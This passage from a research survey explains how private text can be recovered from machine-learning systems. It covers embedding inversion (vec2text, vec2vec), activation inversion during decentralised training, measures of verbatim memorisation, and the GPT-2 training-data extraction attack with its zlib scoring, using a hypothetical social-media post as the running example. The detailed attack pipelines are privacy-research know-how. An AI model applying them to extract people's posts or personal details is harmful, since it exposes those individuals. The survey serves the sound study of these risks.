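Recovery was far above chance. Overfitting alone does not explain this, since the classifier's accuracy was 48% on training posts and 43% on new ones. The classifier had retained a random word that did not help it recognise ordinary posts. This is stronger evidence of memorisation than Text Revealer offers, but it covers very little text. With 100 copies and 100 candidates, the attack found the last two words in 30% of runs and never found the last three.

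The conditions were also extreme. Subreddits averaged 100 training posts each, so 100 copies of the canary probably made up at least half of the examples in the rarest one. Without any supporting canaries, the correct word was among the top 100 in only one run out of ten. An attacker would therefore learn little about an ordinary post that appeared once, even if he already knew most of it. The method is more useful to someone who wants to check whether a company trained on their posts, which is the use Elmahdy and colleagues emphasise. Such a person can plant unusual text, though getting the contrasting versions into other categories may be difficult.

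### From a vector to a set of words

A text embedding gives an attacker much more information about a post than a classifier's output does. A classifier for six emotions outputs six probabilities, and many different texts produce nearly the same six. An embedding often has 768 or 1,536 numbers, computed so that similar texts get similar vectors.

Song and Raghunathan tried to recover the words in a sentence from its vector, ignoring their order. In one version of the attack, the attacker has the embedding model's parameters. The simplest way to embed a text is to average the embeddings of its words, so the attacker first converts the stored vector into an estimate of that average, $m$, with a linear formula fitted on public text. He then looks for a few words that would produce it:

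$$\min_{z \ge 0}\; \lVert V^{\top} z - m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j ,$$

where each row of $V$ is one word's embedding and $z_j$ is the weight of word $j$. The second term penalises large total weights, which favours explanations with few words.

Suppose "chemo" has the embedding (2, 0), "Friday" (0, 2) and "garden" (2, −2), and the average is (1, 1). Weights of 0.5 for "chemo" and 0.5 for "Friday" reproduce it exactly. Weights of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.1 for the three words also reproduce it, but they add up to 1.1 instead of 1, so the attack selects the solution without "garden". It can't distinguish "chemo Friday" from "Friday chemo", since both have the same average.

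In the other version, the attacker can only submit texts to the embedding model and receive their vectors. He embeds many public sentences and trains a second model to predict the words from each vector, one at a time. Song and Raghunathan tested this on 100,000 sentences from books. They measured F1, which combines the share of predicted words that were right with the share of original words found. F1 was 60% for BERT embeddings and 74% for embeddings from ALBERT, a related model. When the attacker's public sentences came from Wikipedia, the scores were 55% and 72%, so he does not need text from the same source as the sentences he is trying to recover.

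### Correcting a guess until the vectors match

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered whole texts in the right order. Their attack, vec2text, looks for the text whose embedding points in the same direction as the stolen vector $e$:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\max_x\; \cos\big(\phi(x), e\big),$$

where $\phi$ is the embedding model and the cosine is 1 for identical directions. Trying every text is impossible, so the attack uses two trained language models:

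1. The first model, the inverter, writes an initial guess from the stolen vector.
2. The attacker submits the guess to the embedding model and gets its vector, $\hat e$.
3. The second model, the corrector, receives the guess, both vectors and their difference, $e - \hat e$, and writes an improved version.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3 up to 50 times. He can also keep several versions at each step and continue with those whose vectors are closest to $e$.

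To prepare the attack, Morris and colleagues embedded five million Wikipedia passages and trained the inverter to reproduce them from their vectors. They then trained the corrector to turn the inverter's wrong guesses into the original passages.

One of their examples is a sentence about Nabo Gass, a German painter born in Ebingen on 25 August 1954. The first guess had the right name but put his birth in Erlangen on 11 August 1974, and the cosine similarity between its vector and the true one was 0.85. The second had the right month and year but the wrong day and town. The third lacked only a comma, and the fourth was exact, with a cosine similarity of 1.00.

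An attacker with a clean vector can therefore check the result without seeing the original. A classifier may be 99% confident about many different texts, but Morris and colleagues found no evidence of two different texts sharing a vector. For the same reason, the recovered text depends much less on what the generator tends to produce than it does in Text Revealer. After 20 rounds, vec2text exactly recovered 50% of passages starting from random tokens and 52% starting from the inverter's guess. A version that was not given the vectors of its own guesses recovered only 4%, even after 50 rounds.

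With 50 rounds and several versions kept at each step, vec2text exactly recovered 92% of 32-token Wikipedia passages from the vectors of GTR-base, an open embedding model from Google. With OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, it exactly recovered 61% of web passages of about 32 tokens but only 8% of those averaging 81 tokens. *Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (Seputis and Langerak, 2025) repeated the experiments and recovered 94% of the Wikipedia passages and again 8% of the long web passages.

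### Tweets, names and handles

Vec2text is one of the few reconstruction attacks that researchers have tested on real social-media text. Morris and colleagues included Signal-1M in their tests, a collection from the *BEIR* benchmark. *BEIR* (2021) describes it as tweets related to news headlines. The tweets average 24 tokens. The researchers scored the recovered text with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many single words and runs of up to four words the recovered text shares with the original.

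Morris and colleagues reported a BLEU score of 81 for the tweets, up from 13 for the inverter's first guess, but Seputis and Langerak measured 58. They suspect Morris and colleagues used a version of the attack model with more training, and note that some of the original tests covered as few as 90 texts, while their own covered 200. Both scores indicate substantial recovery, but BLEU doesn't measure the share of tweets recovered without error. The tweets were about the news and may contain less slang than everyday posts.

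On Quora questions, which average 16 tokens, the two teams got similar BLEU scores of 95.5 and 95.1. Morris and colleagues recovered 66% of these questions exactly. Mara's post has about as many tokens, but the questions probably contain fewer handles and odd abbreviations.

An inverter also works best on texts of the length it was trained on. The only publicly available one for OpenAI's older model was trained on passages of up to 128 tokens, and it recovered 5% of 32-token web passages in Seputis and Langerak's tests, compared with 61% for the unreleased version trained on short passages. Its high score on Quora questions does not fit this pattern, possibly because the questions are complete sentences, whereas the web passages were cut off at 32 tokens. An attacker seeking posts could avoid the problem by training an inverter on posts.

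Morris and colleagues recovered 89% of full names but only 26% of exact notes from hospital records in which researchers had inserted invented names. Errors can affect identifying details, as when "Rhona Arntson" became "Rhona Arpson" in one note, but someone who knew her might still recognise her.

Seputis and Langerak's experiment with leaked passwords is the closest available test for handles, since both are short strings that often mix names with numbers. They embedded each password on its own with OpenAI's older model and recovered 36% of easy ones, such as "sandy13", and 4% of hard ones. They recovered none from GTR-base embeddings. The experiment shows that a string can be recovered even if it has no dictionary meaning. But recovering "@tomek_b" from the vector of a whole post is a different task, because the vector mostly encodes the rest of the post.

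### Current commercial models

Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, tested vec2text on newer embedding services from OpenAI and Mistral. They used texts of 60 to 80 characters, slightly longer than Mara's post, and allowed only five corrections, keeping one version at each step. The table gives the share of 800 texts in each category that they recovered exactly, ignoring capitalisation and spaces at either end.

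| Text | GTR-base | OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | Mistral mistral-embed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health-related instructions to a chatbot | 14.8% | 47.4% | 31.6% |
| General instructions | 11.1% | 24.5% | 18.5% |
| The same instructions, paraphrased | 8.1% | 19.8% | 12.6% |
| Wikipedia | 9.0% | 14.4% | 9.9% |

Morris and colleagues recovered 92% of passages from GTR-base, but its score here never exceeds 15%. The main differences are the much shorter search and the different texts, so the lower scores do not mean that embeddings have become safer since 2023. Seputis and Langerak found that more corrections and more versions per step both improve recovery, so the scores for the commercial models are probably well below what a patient attacker could achieve.

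Elaasar and Lopes did not test recovery without the vectors, so some of it could come from predictable wording. They suggest this explanation for the health-related texts, which often begin with phrases like "What are the symptoms of". That makes 47% a poor estimate for posts about illness, which people write in many different ways. Elaasar and Lopes also did not measure how often names or numbers were recovered.

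Preparing the attack on OpenAI's model took about 62 hours on five graphics cards. Once trained, the inverter and corrector work on any number of vectors from the same model. Because many services use the same few embedding models, an attacker can reuse them against several databases.

### What the attacker needs to know about the vectors

Much of the work since vec2text has reduced the preparation or access that an attacker needs. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes two such methods. ALGEN, by Chen and colleagues (2025), trains a text generator on public data for the attacker's own embedding model, then uses a few leaked vectors to fit a linear formula that converts the victim's vectors into the attacker's format. Zero2Text, by Kim and colleagues (2026), needs neither leaked examples nor a trained inverter. An existing language model generates candidate sentences, and the attacker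 queries the victim's embedding model to find which come closest to the target vector. Each reply also improves the conversion between the two formats, so the attacker can rank further candidates with his own model.

These methods still need access to the embedding model or some matching pairs of texts and vectors. Someone who steals a database without knowing which model produced it has neither. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, developed a method called vec2vec for this case. It assumes that different embedding models arrange texts in similar patterns, even though their numbers look unrelated. Vec2vec learns to convert the unknown vectors into the format of a known model by meeting several requirements together:

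- A second network should be unable to distinguish the converted vectors from real vectors of the known model.
- Converting a vector to the other format and back should return the original.
- Texts that were close together before conversion should remain close afterwards.

Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec on Wikipedia-based text and tested it on tweets, among other collections. For most pairs of models, over 90% of converted tweet vectors were closer to the same tweet's true vector than to any other. The rate fell to 53% for one pair and was often far lower for medical records. These rates measure how well the vectors were converted, not how much text an attacker can read from them. Jha and colleagues say the extracted information is enough to classify documents and infer attributes, such as the topic of an email, which is well short of recovering a post word for word.

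Small changes to the vectors can also weaken the attack. When Morris and colleagues added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to each number, vec2text's BLEU score fell to 13% of its original value, while search quality fell by only 2%. Seputis and Langerak rounded the numbers to 8 bits, which lowered BLEU from 59 to 19 on a collection of arguments but only from 36 to 27 on Quora questions. Both teams tested inverters trained on clean vectors, so an attacker who expected the changes might do better. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) proposes such an attack, in which the inverter is trained together with a component that removes noise before the text is generated.

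### Why deleting the post may not be enough

Embedding inversion can recover any text a service has encoded, even if no model was trained on it. Suppose a platform computes a vector for Mara's post with an embedding model that OpenAI finished training years earlier. The post did not affect the model's parameters, so no attack on those parameters could reveal it. But someone who obtains the vector and can query the model may recover the post. Training the embedding model with differential privacy would not prevent this, because that only limits what the model reveals about its training data, and the attacker recovers the post from its vector.

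According to Elaasar and Lopes, search engines and recommendation systems routinely store such vectors. If a platform deletes Mara's post from the main database but keeps its vector in the search index, it may still hold the post in recoverable form. The same applies to an outside company that receives only vectors because the platform considers them harmless.

None of these experiments used vectors from a social platform's own systems, and the risk depends on what a platform stores. Storing one vector per post matches the conditions of the published attacks. A vector that summarises everything a user has read or written combines many texts, which these attacks were not designed to separate. Morris and colleagues recommend taking the same precautions with embeddings as with the original text, which is reasonable for vectors of single short posts.

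### Reading training text as it passes between machines

An attacker can also invert internal vectors during training, which recovers training data. In one form of decentralised training, used when a model is too large for any one participant's hardware, several participants each run some of the model's layers. One machine passes each text's internal vectors, called activations, to the next. In federated learning, by contrast, each phone has the complete model.

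Dai, Lu and Zhou (2025), in *Stealing Training Data from Large Language Models in Decentralized Training*, studied an honest-but-curious participant in such a chain. She has only her own layers, so she cannot run the whole model to match gradients. But she receives the activations for every training text, and people often fine-tune a model whose original version is public. Her attack has three steps:

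1. Run public text through the early layers of the original model and record the activations that would reach her machine.
2. Train a second language model to turn these activations back into text.
3. Apply it to the activations that arrive during the real training.

This works because fine-tuning changes the early layers very little. In Dai and colleagues' tests, early-layer activations for the same text were almost identical before and after fine-tuning. The attacker also has an easier task than someone with a stolen text embedding, because activations include a separate vector for each token, in order, instead of one vector for the whole text.

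Dai and colleagues divided the training among six machines and assumed that the attacker controlled the third. The attacker trained an inverter on Wikipedia text. On OpenWebText, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, ROUGE-L was between 93% and 95% for three language models. The collection does not contain the users' own posts or comments. The table shows how often the attack recovered made-up personal details with every letter and digit correct.

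| Detail | GPT2-XL | Bloom-7B1 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of birth | 100% | 99% | 95% |
| Street address | 56% | 57% | 41% |
| Email address | 55% | 62% | 42% |
| Phone number | 25% | 42% | 16% |
| Long random identifier | 17% | 4% | 10% |

The paper's introduction attributes the 62% figure for email addresses to GPT2-XL, but its results section attributes it to Bloom-7B1. For comparison, Dai and colleagues prompted the finished models with a person's other details and asked for the email address. They recovered 4% of addresses from GPT2-XL, 18% from Bloom-7B1 and none from Llama 3 8B. A participant in training could therefore obtain details that the finished model rarely reveals when prompted this way.

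The scoring ignored spaces and special characters, and the attack often lost the "@" sign or replaced uncommon words. It would probably make similar mistakes with handles and unusual spellings, although the rest of Mara's post should be easy to read. The attack was also less accurate when the attacker's machine was further along the chain, where fine-tuning changes the activations more.

The inverter must have the same architecture as the model being trained. When Dai and colleagues replaced a Bloom inverter with one based on Mistral, it still worked on activations from the original public model but failed almost completely on those from the fine-tuned one. This requirement offers little protection in practice, because the attacker can usually identify the architecture from the layers she runs.

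## Verbatim memorisation: definitions, measurement and causes

In Dai and colleagues' tests, prompting a finished model revealed far fewer email addresses than inverting activations did, but anyone who can use a chatbot can try prompting. Prompting works only if the model has memorised the text. Researchers measure memorisation in several ways, and the same post can count as memorised under one measure but not another.

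### Ranking a planted secret

One early measure, exposure, comes from *The Secret Sharer* (2018). The tester plants a canary in a fixed format, such as "The random number is" followed by nine random digits. After training, she computes the probability the model gives to every number that could have stood there and sorts the list. If the planted number has rank $r$ among the set of candidates $R$,

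$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2 r .$$

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so a planted number that the model ranks first has the maximum exposure of $\log_2 10^9$, or about 30 bits. A planted number ranked 1,000th has an exposure of about 20 bits, and someone guessing in the model's order would find it on the thousandth try. Guessing without the model would take 500 million tries on average. A number that was never in the training data has a median exposure of 1 bit.

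In the experiment behind this example, a small network trained on financial news gave the planted number, 281265017, the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed in one digit. But the model's most likely first digit was 0, so always choosing the most likely next digit would never have produced the secret, even though it had the maximum exposure.

Exposure is useful because it detects traces of memorisation that do not appear in the model's output. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) uses it this way to study fine-tuning. But the value depends on the set of candidates, and the exposure of a four-digit PIN, for example, cannot exceed 13.3 bits. An ordinary post also has no natural list of alternatives. A tester could rank "St Anne's" against other hospitals, but she would have to choose the list herself, and well-known hospitals would rank high whether or not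 the model had seen Mara's post.

### Continuing a true beginning

For ordinary text, researchers usually measure memorisation from the model's output. *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2020) calls a string $k$-eidetic memorised if some prompt makes the model produce it as the most likely continuation and at most $k$ training documents contain it. Cases with a low $k$ are the worrying ones, because the string may be something like one user's diagnosis, which perhaps only one document contains, rather than a city's postcode, which appears in thousands.

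The count $k$ is the number of training documents that contain a string, not the number of times the string occurs. One string that the attack recovered from GPT-2 came from a single document that repeated it 311 times, and GPT-2's training made about 12 passes over the data. A model may therefore have trained on a string many times even when $k$ is 1. The definition also allows too many prompts, since a model will output almost any sentence when instructed to repeat it.

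Tests for discoverable memorisation use a fixed prompt. In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) gave the model the true beginning of a training text and let it continue by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. They counted the text as memorised if the next 50 tokens matched exactly. This makes models easy to compare, but the tester must already have the text, and the test misses anything that a different prompt or a second attempt would have produced. It also can't be applied to Mara's post, which is shorter than 50 tokens.

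### Counting repeated tries

A chatbot usually picks each token at random in proportion to its probability, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) describes a training text in which one true token ranked second and all the tokens after it ranked first. Greedy decoding took the wrong token at that point and then wrote something else. The paper therefore measures whether a model would produce the text at least once in $n$ tries with a chosen probability. If each independent try succeeds with probability $q$,

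$$\Pr[\text{at least once}] = 1 - (1-q)^n .$$

Suppose that a model given "Second round of chemo" has a 0.001 probability of writing the rest of Mara's post exactly, but assigns "Monday" a slightly higher probability than the post's actual word, "Friday". Greedy decoding will always write "Monday". With random sampling, the exact post appears at least once in a thousand tries with probability $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63%, and in three thousand tries with probability 95%. An attacker would also collect hundreds of versions with other days and hospitals, and she couldn't use this calculation to identify the real one.

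In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured how generating several outputs per prompt affects the chance of reproducing training text. They gave three open models the first 50 tokens of training documents and searched the training data for passages from the outputs. Between 9% and 14% of single outputs contained a match of at least 50 tokens. With ten outputs per prompt, 21% to 36% of prompts produced such a match at least once.

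None of these measures shows directly that training on a text caused the result. Counterfactual memorisation does. In the survey by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), *Memorization in deep learning*, it is the difference

$$\operatorname{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{f \leftarrow A(D)}\,[M(f,x)] - \mathbb{E}_{f' \leftarrow A(D \setminus x)}\,[M(f',x)],$$

where $A$ is the training procedure, $D$ the data and $M$ a score for how well a model predicts the text $x$. The first average covers models trained with the text and the second covers models trained without it. Estimating it can take hundreds or thousands of training runs, which is impractical for large models. Controlled studies instead insert randomly chosen texts into the training data and compare them with similar texts that they left out.

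### Repetition

GPT-2 provided early evidence that language models memorise text that nobody had planted in the training data. One document in its training data listed links to Reddit threads, many of them repeated. Carlini and colleagues prompted the model with the beginning of a link and sampled 10,000 continuations. Of the links they list, the largest GPT-2 produced all that occurred at least 33 times and none of the three that occurred 17 times or fewer. Training made about 12 passes over the data, so 33 occurrences means roughly 400 exposures. The test covered only the links, not the text of the posts they led to.

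The 2022 scaling study extended this to a large sample from the Pile, an 825-gigabyte text collection, using the GPT-Neo family of models. The share of memorised texts rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of copies, from two copies to about 900. Carlini and colleagues deliberately over-sampled repeated text, so these percentages do not describe the whole collection. They estimated that the largest model, with 6 billion parameters, had memorised at least 1% of the whole collection.

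Text that people copy often may also be easier to learn, so natural repeats leave it uncertain whether repetition itself causes memorisation. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) removed this doubt by randomly assigning texts to be inserted into the training data 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. They trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered the model's loss on it, but a difference in word-for-word reproduction appeared only at 16 copies. Tests that count only exact output will therefore miss weaker memorisation.

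Sixteen copies of an invented biography also exposed personal details. Given the rest of the biography and a list of possible answers, the same model almost always picked the missing detail correctly. Its accuracy fell sharply when the attacker knew only the person's name.

The effect of repetition depends on the size of the training collection. Hubble models trained on five times as much text memorised the same insertions less strongly on nearly all tasks. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, thirty times Hubble's larger collection, so twenty reposts should lead to less memorisation there. But the largest Llama 3 models are much bigger than Hubble's, which increases memorisation.

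In fine-tuning, repetition comes mainly from the number of passes over the data. *FictionalQA* (2025) trained models repeatedly on invented documents mixed with web text, and the models learned to complete the documents word for word. They almost never did so for matched documents left out of training. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) notes that few studies have measured how verbatim memorisation scales in fine-tuned models, so curves from pretraining may not reliably predict memorisation in a classifier or chatbot fine-tuned on posts.

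Whether a model learns to reproduce repeated text depends partly on how it is trained. *Apertus* (2025) trained two open models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, using a loss that skips some tokens. It found no verbatim memorisation of inserted book passages, even after 128 exposures.

### Model size and prompt length

In the scaling study, a tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of memorised texts by 19 percentage points. Larger models also predict unseen text better, so to check that the increase reflected memorisation, Carlini and colleagues ran the same prompts on GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection. GPT-2 completed about 6% of the texts, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Hubble confirmed the effect of size with identical training data. Its 8-billion-parameter model needed fewer copies of a text than the smaller model to show memorisation.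 In *Shared Path* (2025), however, the largest model in one multilingual family memorised less than a smaller one.

A longer prompt extracts more memorised text from the same model. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33% of the sampled texts when given 50 tokens of context and 65% when given 450. Adding even two words can make a large difference. When Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 with "3.14159", it gave the first 25 digits of pi correctly, but when they prompted it with "pi is 3.14159", it gave the first 799.

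This partly protects short posts, since Mara's fifteen-token post is too short to supply a 50-token prompt. A longer prompt would have to come from the text before her post in the training document. If the developer kept Reddit threads together, an attacker could copy the earlier comments from the site and use them as the prompt. If the developer stored each comment separately, those comments would not have preceded her post in training and would probably help much less.

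### When the model sees the text

To test the effect of timing, Wei and colleagues also trained smaller Hubble models on 100 billion tokens and inserted all copies of the text during one part of training. Text inserted only in the first quarter was no longer memorised by the end of training. Inserting the copies only in the last quarter led to more memorisation than spreading them throughout training.

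Other findings seem to point the opposite way. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that much of the memorisation in Pythia-1B happened early in training. This is compatible with the previous result if the memorised passages kept recurring, because the model could then learn them early and retain them through repetition. In Apertus, passages introduced during the first 9 trillion tokens seemed better memorised than those introduced in the next 3 trillion, but this is weak evidence because neither Apertus model reproduced passages above the baseline rate.

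Fine-tuning on posts puts them at the end of training, when Hubble's models memorised most. A post from the original pretraining data is more likely to be forgotten, unless other people keep copying it.

### Whether rare text is easier to memorise

A model can memorise a random number that is useless for predicting anything else. *The Secret Sharer* reports that after training on data with a single planted sentence containing a social security number, a model could complete the number from its first few digits, even though training had stopped before the model began to overfit.

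The controlled evidence is weaker for the claim that rare text is easier to memorise than common text. Hubble's smaller models memorised passages from popular and unpopular books about equally well, and the larger ones memorised those from popular books slightly better. The models also memorised email addresses, occupations and long identifiers to different degrees, so a model may retain one fact from a text but not another. Rarity more clearly makes a match stronger evidence of memorisation, because nobody could guess the long random strings that GPT-2 reproduced.

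The text most like social media in these experiments is Hubble's set of chats, in which each speaker has an invented username and a described personality. Given a description and ten usernames, the model picked the right username at best 34% of the time for chats repeated 64 times, compared with 10% for guessing. When it had to choose the description from the username, it did hardly better than chance. A model can therefore link a username to a person's traits from what they wrote, but in this test it did so unreliably even after heavy repetition.

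### Why altered copies count

People rarely repeat a post exactly; they quote half of it, add a comment or change a name in a joke. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such near-copies contribute to memorisation. They trained four existing models further on data containing 100-token canaries and altered copies of them. They then tested how well a membership inference attack recognised the original canary, and calculated how many exact copies would have produced the same result. The table gives the value of one altered copy, measured in exact copies, for GPT-Neo 1.3B.

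| Change to the copy | Value in exact copies |
|---|---|
| One random token inserted between blocks of 20 tokens | 0.83 |
| Ten random tokens inserted between blocks of 20 tokens | 0.70 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced with plausible alternatives | 0.65 |
| 10 of 100 tokens replaced at random | 0.54 |
| Order reversed for 10% of token pairs | 0.53 |
| 50 of 100 tokens replaced | 0.19 |
| Paraphrase by GPT-4o | 0.34 |
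| Paraphrase by Llama 3 8B | 0.13 |

Ten copies with a tenth of their tokens replaced by plausible alternatives thus have about the same effect as six or seven exact copies. Shared wording matters more than shared meaning. A copy with 15 tokens replaced at random contributed more (0.43) than the best paraphrase, even though the replacements distort its meaning.

A model can learn a fact without memorising any particular wording of it. Wei and colleagues trained models on many rewordings of the same biographies, and attackers could still extract the personal details. When the biographies were repeated many times, an attacker who knew only a person's name did better against the larger of these models than against one trained on exact copies. If Mara's friends retell her news in their own words, the model is less likely to reproduce her sentence but may still learn about the chemotherapy.

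Near-copies are common in training data. Shilov and colleagues searched part of SlimPajama, a dataset whose developers had already removed near-identical documents. Passages with 1,000 exact copies had, on average, about 4,000 more versions within 14 edits. Less repeated text will have fewer, but the counts suggest that exact copies are only part of the repetition in training data. Their earlier paper, *Mosaic Memory* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024), found that almost 30% of repeated sequences in the Pile also had a near-copy with at most four changed tokens. The 2022 scaling study counted only exact copies, so its repetition curve probably includes some of the effect of near-copies.

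The tests used artificial canaries and web text, so applying them to social media is an inference:

- A repost with "RT" and a handle in front contains the full original and should count almost as an exact copy.
- A reply that quotes a post piece by piece, with comments in between, resembles the copies with inserted tokens.
- A copied joke with a new name or place resembles the copies with replaced tokens, and one that somebody retells from memory is closer to a paraphrase.

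Each change to a short post may remove a larger share of the wording it has in common with the original. Replacing the day and the handle in Mara's post alters about five of its fifteen tokens, which leaves a much smaller share unchanged than altering ten tokens in a hundred.

Near-copies also complicate deletion. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes an experiment on 1,000 passages that a version of OLMo-2-1B had memorised. Every training sequence that contained one of them word for word was replaced, and the model was retrained. It still completed a significant fraction of the passages. Near-copies left in the training data could explain this, but many of the memorised texts were software licences, which the model may have completed because their wording is easy to predict.

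### Telling memorised text from predictable text

To separate these explanations, one needs to know how well the model completes similar text that it has never seen. In July 2026, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, turned this comparison into a formal test:

1. Collect $N$ control texts that match the candidate in source, format and length but are not in the training data, even as near-copies.
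2. Give the model the beginning of each text and compute the probability that it writes the true ending.
3. Count the controls that score at least as high as the candidate, and compute

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{controls scoring at least as high}\}}{N+1}.$$

4. Conclude that the model memorised the candidate only if $\hat p$ is no larger than a false-positive rate chosen in advance.

Suppose a tester compares Mara's post with 999 similar posts written after the model's training cutoff, and four of them score at least as high as hers. Then $\hat p$ is 5/1,000, or 0.5%, which is below a 1% limit. If twenty scored that high, $\hat p$ would be above the limit and the tester could not claim memorisation, though the model might still have memorised the post.

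Cooper and colleagues applied the test to OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the training cutoff and 5,000 controls from after it. Using greedy decoding, the model reproduced 7.54% of the ten-token endings it had trained on. The false-positive rate, measured on the controls, was 1.84%, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation could be ordinary predictability. For 50-token endings, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match among the controls was text that had been in the training data.

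The probabilities of the endings show the same problem. In one comparison, a 10-token ending needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, while a 50-token ending needed only 0.0000089. When Cooper and colleagues limited false positives to about 0.1% and subtracted them, they found memorisation in 2.64% of the long endings and 1.06% of the short ones. The model had completed short endings far more often, but those completions were weaker evidence of memorisation.

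A text can also pass the test but be practically impossible to extract. Cooper and colleagues compared *The Da Vinci Code*, which was in the training data of Llama 3.1 70B, with a later book by the same author. By this test, the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 tries. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to appear, even at a thousand tries per second. They therefore reserve "extractable memorisation" for text that passes the test and that the model will almost certainly produce within a realistic number of tries.

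### The difficulty with short posts

If an attacker supplies "Second round of chemo at", about ten tokens of Mara's post remain. At that length, a quarter of OLMo 2's matches could have been due to predictability. The strength of the evidence also depends on how surprising the tokens are. Continuing with "on Friday" is very weak evidence of memorisation because the phrase is easy to predict. Even the handle might come from other posts that mention Tomek, in which case the model has memorised his name and not Mara's post.

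Good controls are also harder to find for posts than for encyclopedia articles. Newer posts contain new slang and news, which an older model predicts badly, so using them as controls would set the threshold too low and make older posts look memorised. Old jokes reposted after the training cutoff have the opposite effect, because the model has already seen them. Cooper and colleagues had this second problem with a recent *Hunger Games* novel that repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe, and they removed the quotations before setting the threshold.

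A breakdown by source would show whether models memorise Reddit posts more or less than other text. Barmina and colleagues came close to providing one when they traced the output of OLMo 3 through its pretraining data, Dolma 3, which contains roughly 6 trillion tokens. They sorted long matches by kind of text, and of 100 they inspected from unprompted output, 72 were code or coding exercises. Those categories do not separate Reddit posts from other writing, and a 50-token minimum for matches would exclude most posts. A lower minimum would include chance matches, since even prompts absent from the training data shared stretches of 6.5 to 8 tokens with it on average. To measure memorisation of Reddit posts fairly, researchers would have to count shorter matches and subtract the rate for comparable posts that were not in the model's training data.

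## Extracting posts and personal details from trained models

Most tests of memorisation start from a text the tester already has. An attacker usually has no such text, but can generate a lot of text with the model and look for passages it probably copied from its training data.

### Searching GPT-2's output for copied text

Carlini and colleagues carried out this attack in 2020 on the largest GPT-2 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They proceeded as follows:

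1. Generate 200,000 outputs of 256 tokens in each of three ways. In one, the model starts from nothing. In another, it also starts from nothing but picks its first 20 tokens more randomly, which makes the openings more varied. In the third, it continues five to ten tokens from a web page.
2. Score every output with six different measures of how likely it is to be a copy.
3. For each of the 18 combinations, remove near-duplicates and pick 100 outputs from the 1,000 with the best scores.
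4. Search the web for these outputs, and ask OpenAI to check the apparent matches against the training data.

The obvious score is the model's average loss, but GPT-2 also has a very low loss when it writes "I love you" over and over. The better measures compare its loss with how predictable the text is by another standard. One of them uses zlib, an ordinary file compression program:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{average loss}}{\text{size in bits after compression}} .$$

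Suppose GPT-2 has an average loss of 0.5 on both a page repeating "I love you" and a page of somebody's contact details. If zlib compresses the first to 250 bits and the second to 5,000, dividing the loss by the compressed size gives scores of 0.002 and 0.0001. The lower score suggests that GPT-2 may have memorised the contact details, because it predicts them easily although they contain little repetition.

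Of the 1,800 outputs the researchers checked, 604 contained text from the training data. The most successful method, which prompted the model with openings from web text and ranked the outputs using zlib, found training text in 67 of 100 outputs. Ranking by loss alone found it in 9 of 100 when the model generated text without a prompt. These rates apply only to the most suspicious outputs. The 604 matches are 0.1% of all 600,000 outputs, but this is a minimum because the researchers checked so few.

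Much of the copied text was harmless, such as news, error logs and software licences. But 46 matches named individuals outside the news, 32 contained contact details such as phone numbers or Twitter accounts, and 15 contained pseudonyms. One output gave a person's full name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number, which the person had published as the contact for a software project. Another contained the usernames of six people in a chat-room conversation found in only one training document. The zlib score mostly found widely copied text. Comparing GPT-2 with its smaller versions found more of the rare strings, so an attacker looking for personal details might prefer that method even though it found fewer matches overall.

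OpenAI built the training data from pages linked on Reddit, not from the posts and comments around the links, so the attack doesn't measure how much Reddit text can be extracted from a model. It still recovered a little social-media text. Twelve matches were tweets or quotes by Donald Trump, which people copy far more often than an ordinary user's posts.

One GPT-2 output began with a pornography producer's Instagram biography and then falsely described an American fashion model as a pornography actress. Memorised text can therefore harm people other than its subject. GPT-2 also reproduced text from pages that had since disappeared from the web.

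The attack is hard to aim at a particular person. When Carlini and colleagues prompted GPT-2 again with the web text openings that had led to 273 of the matched passages, it did not reliably reproduce any of those passages. It reproduced nearly all of them when given all the text that had come before each one.

### Models trained on Reddit posts and messages

In *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models*, Inan, Ramadan and colleagues (2021) describe a check that a developer can run before releasing a model, and test it on actual Reddit posts. The developer feeds the model its own training posts and records every unbroken run of correct predictions. Given "Second round of", a model might correctly predict "chemo", "at" and "St" but then wrongly predict "Mary's". The developer counts how many users' posts contain "chemo at St". If only Mara's do, the run counts as a leak of text unique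 to one user.

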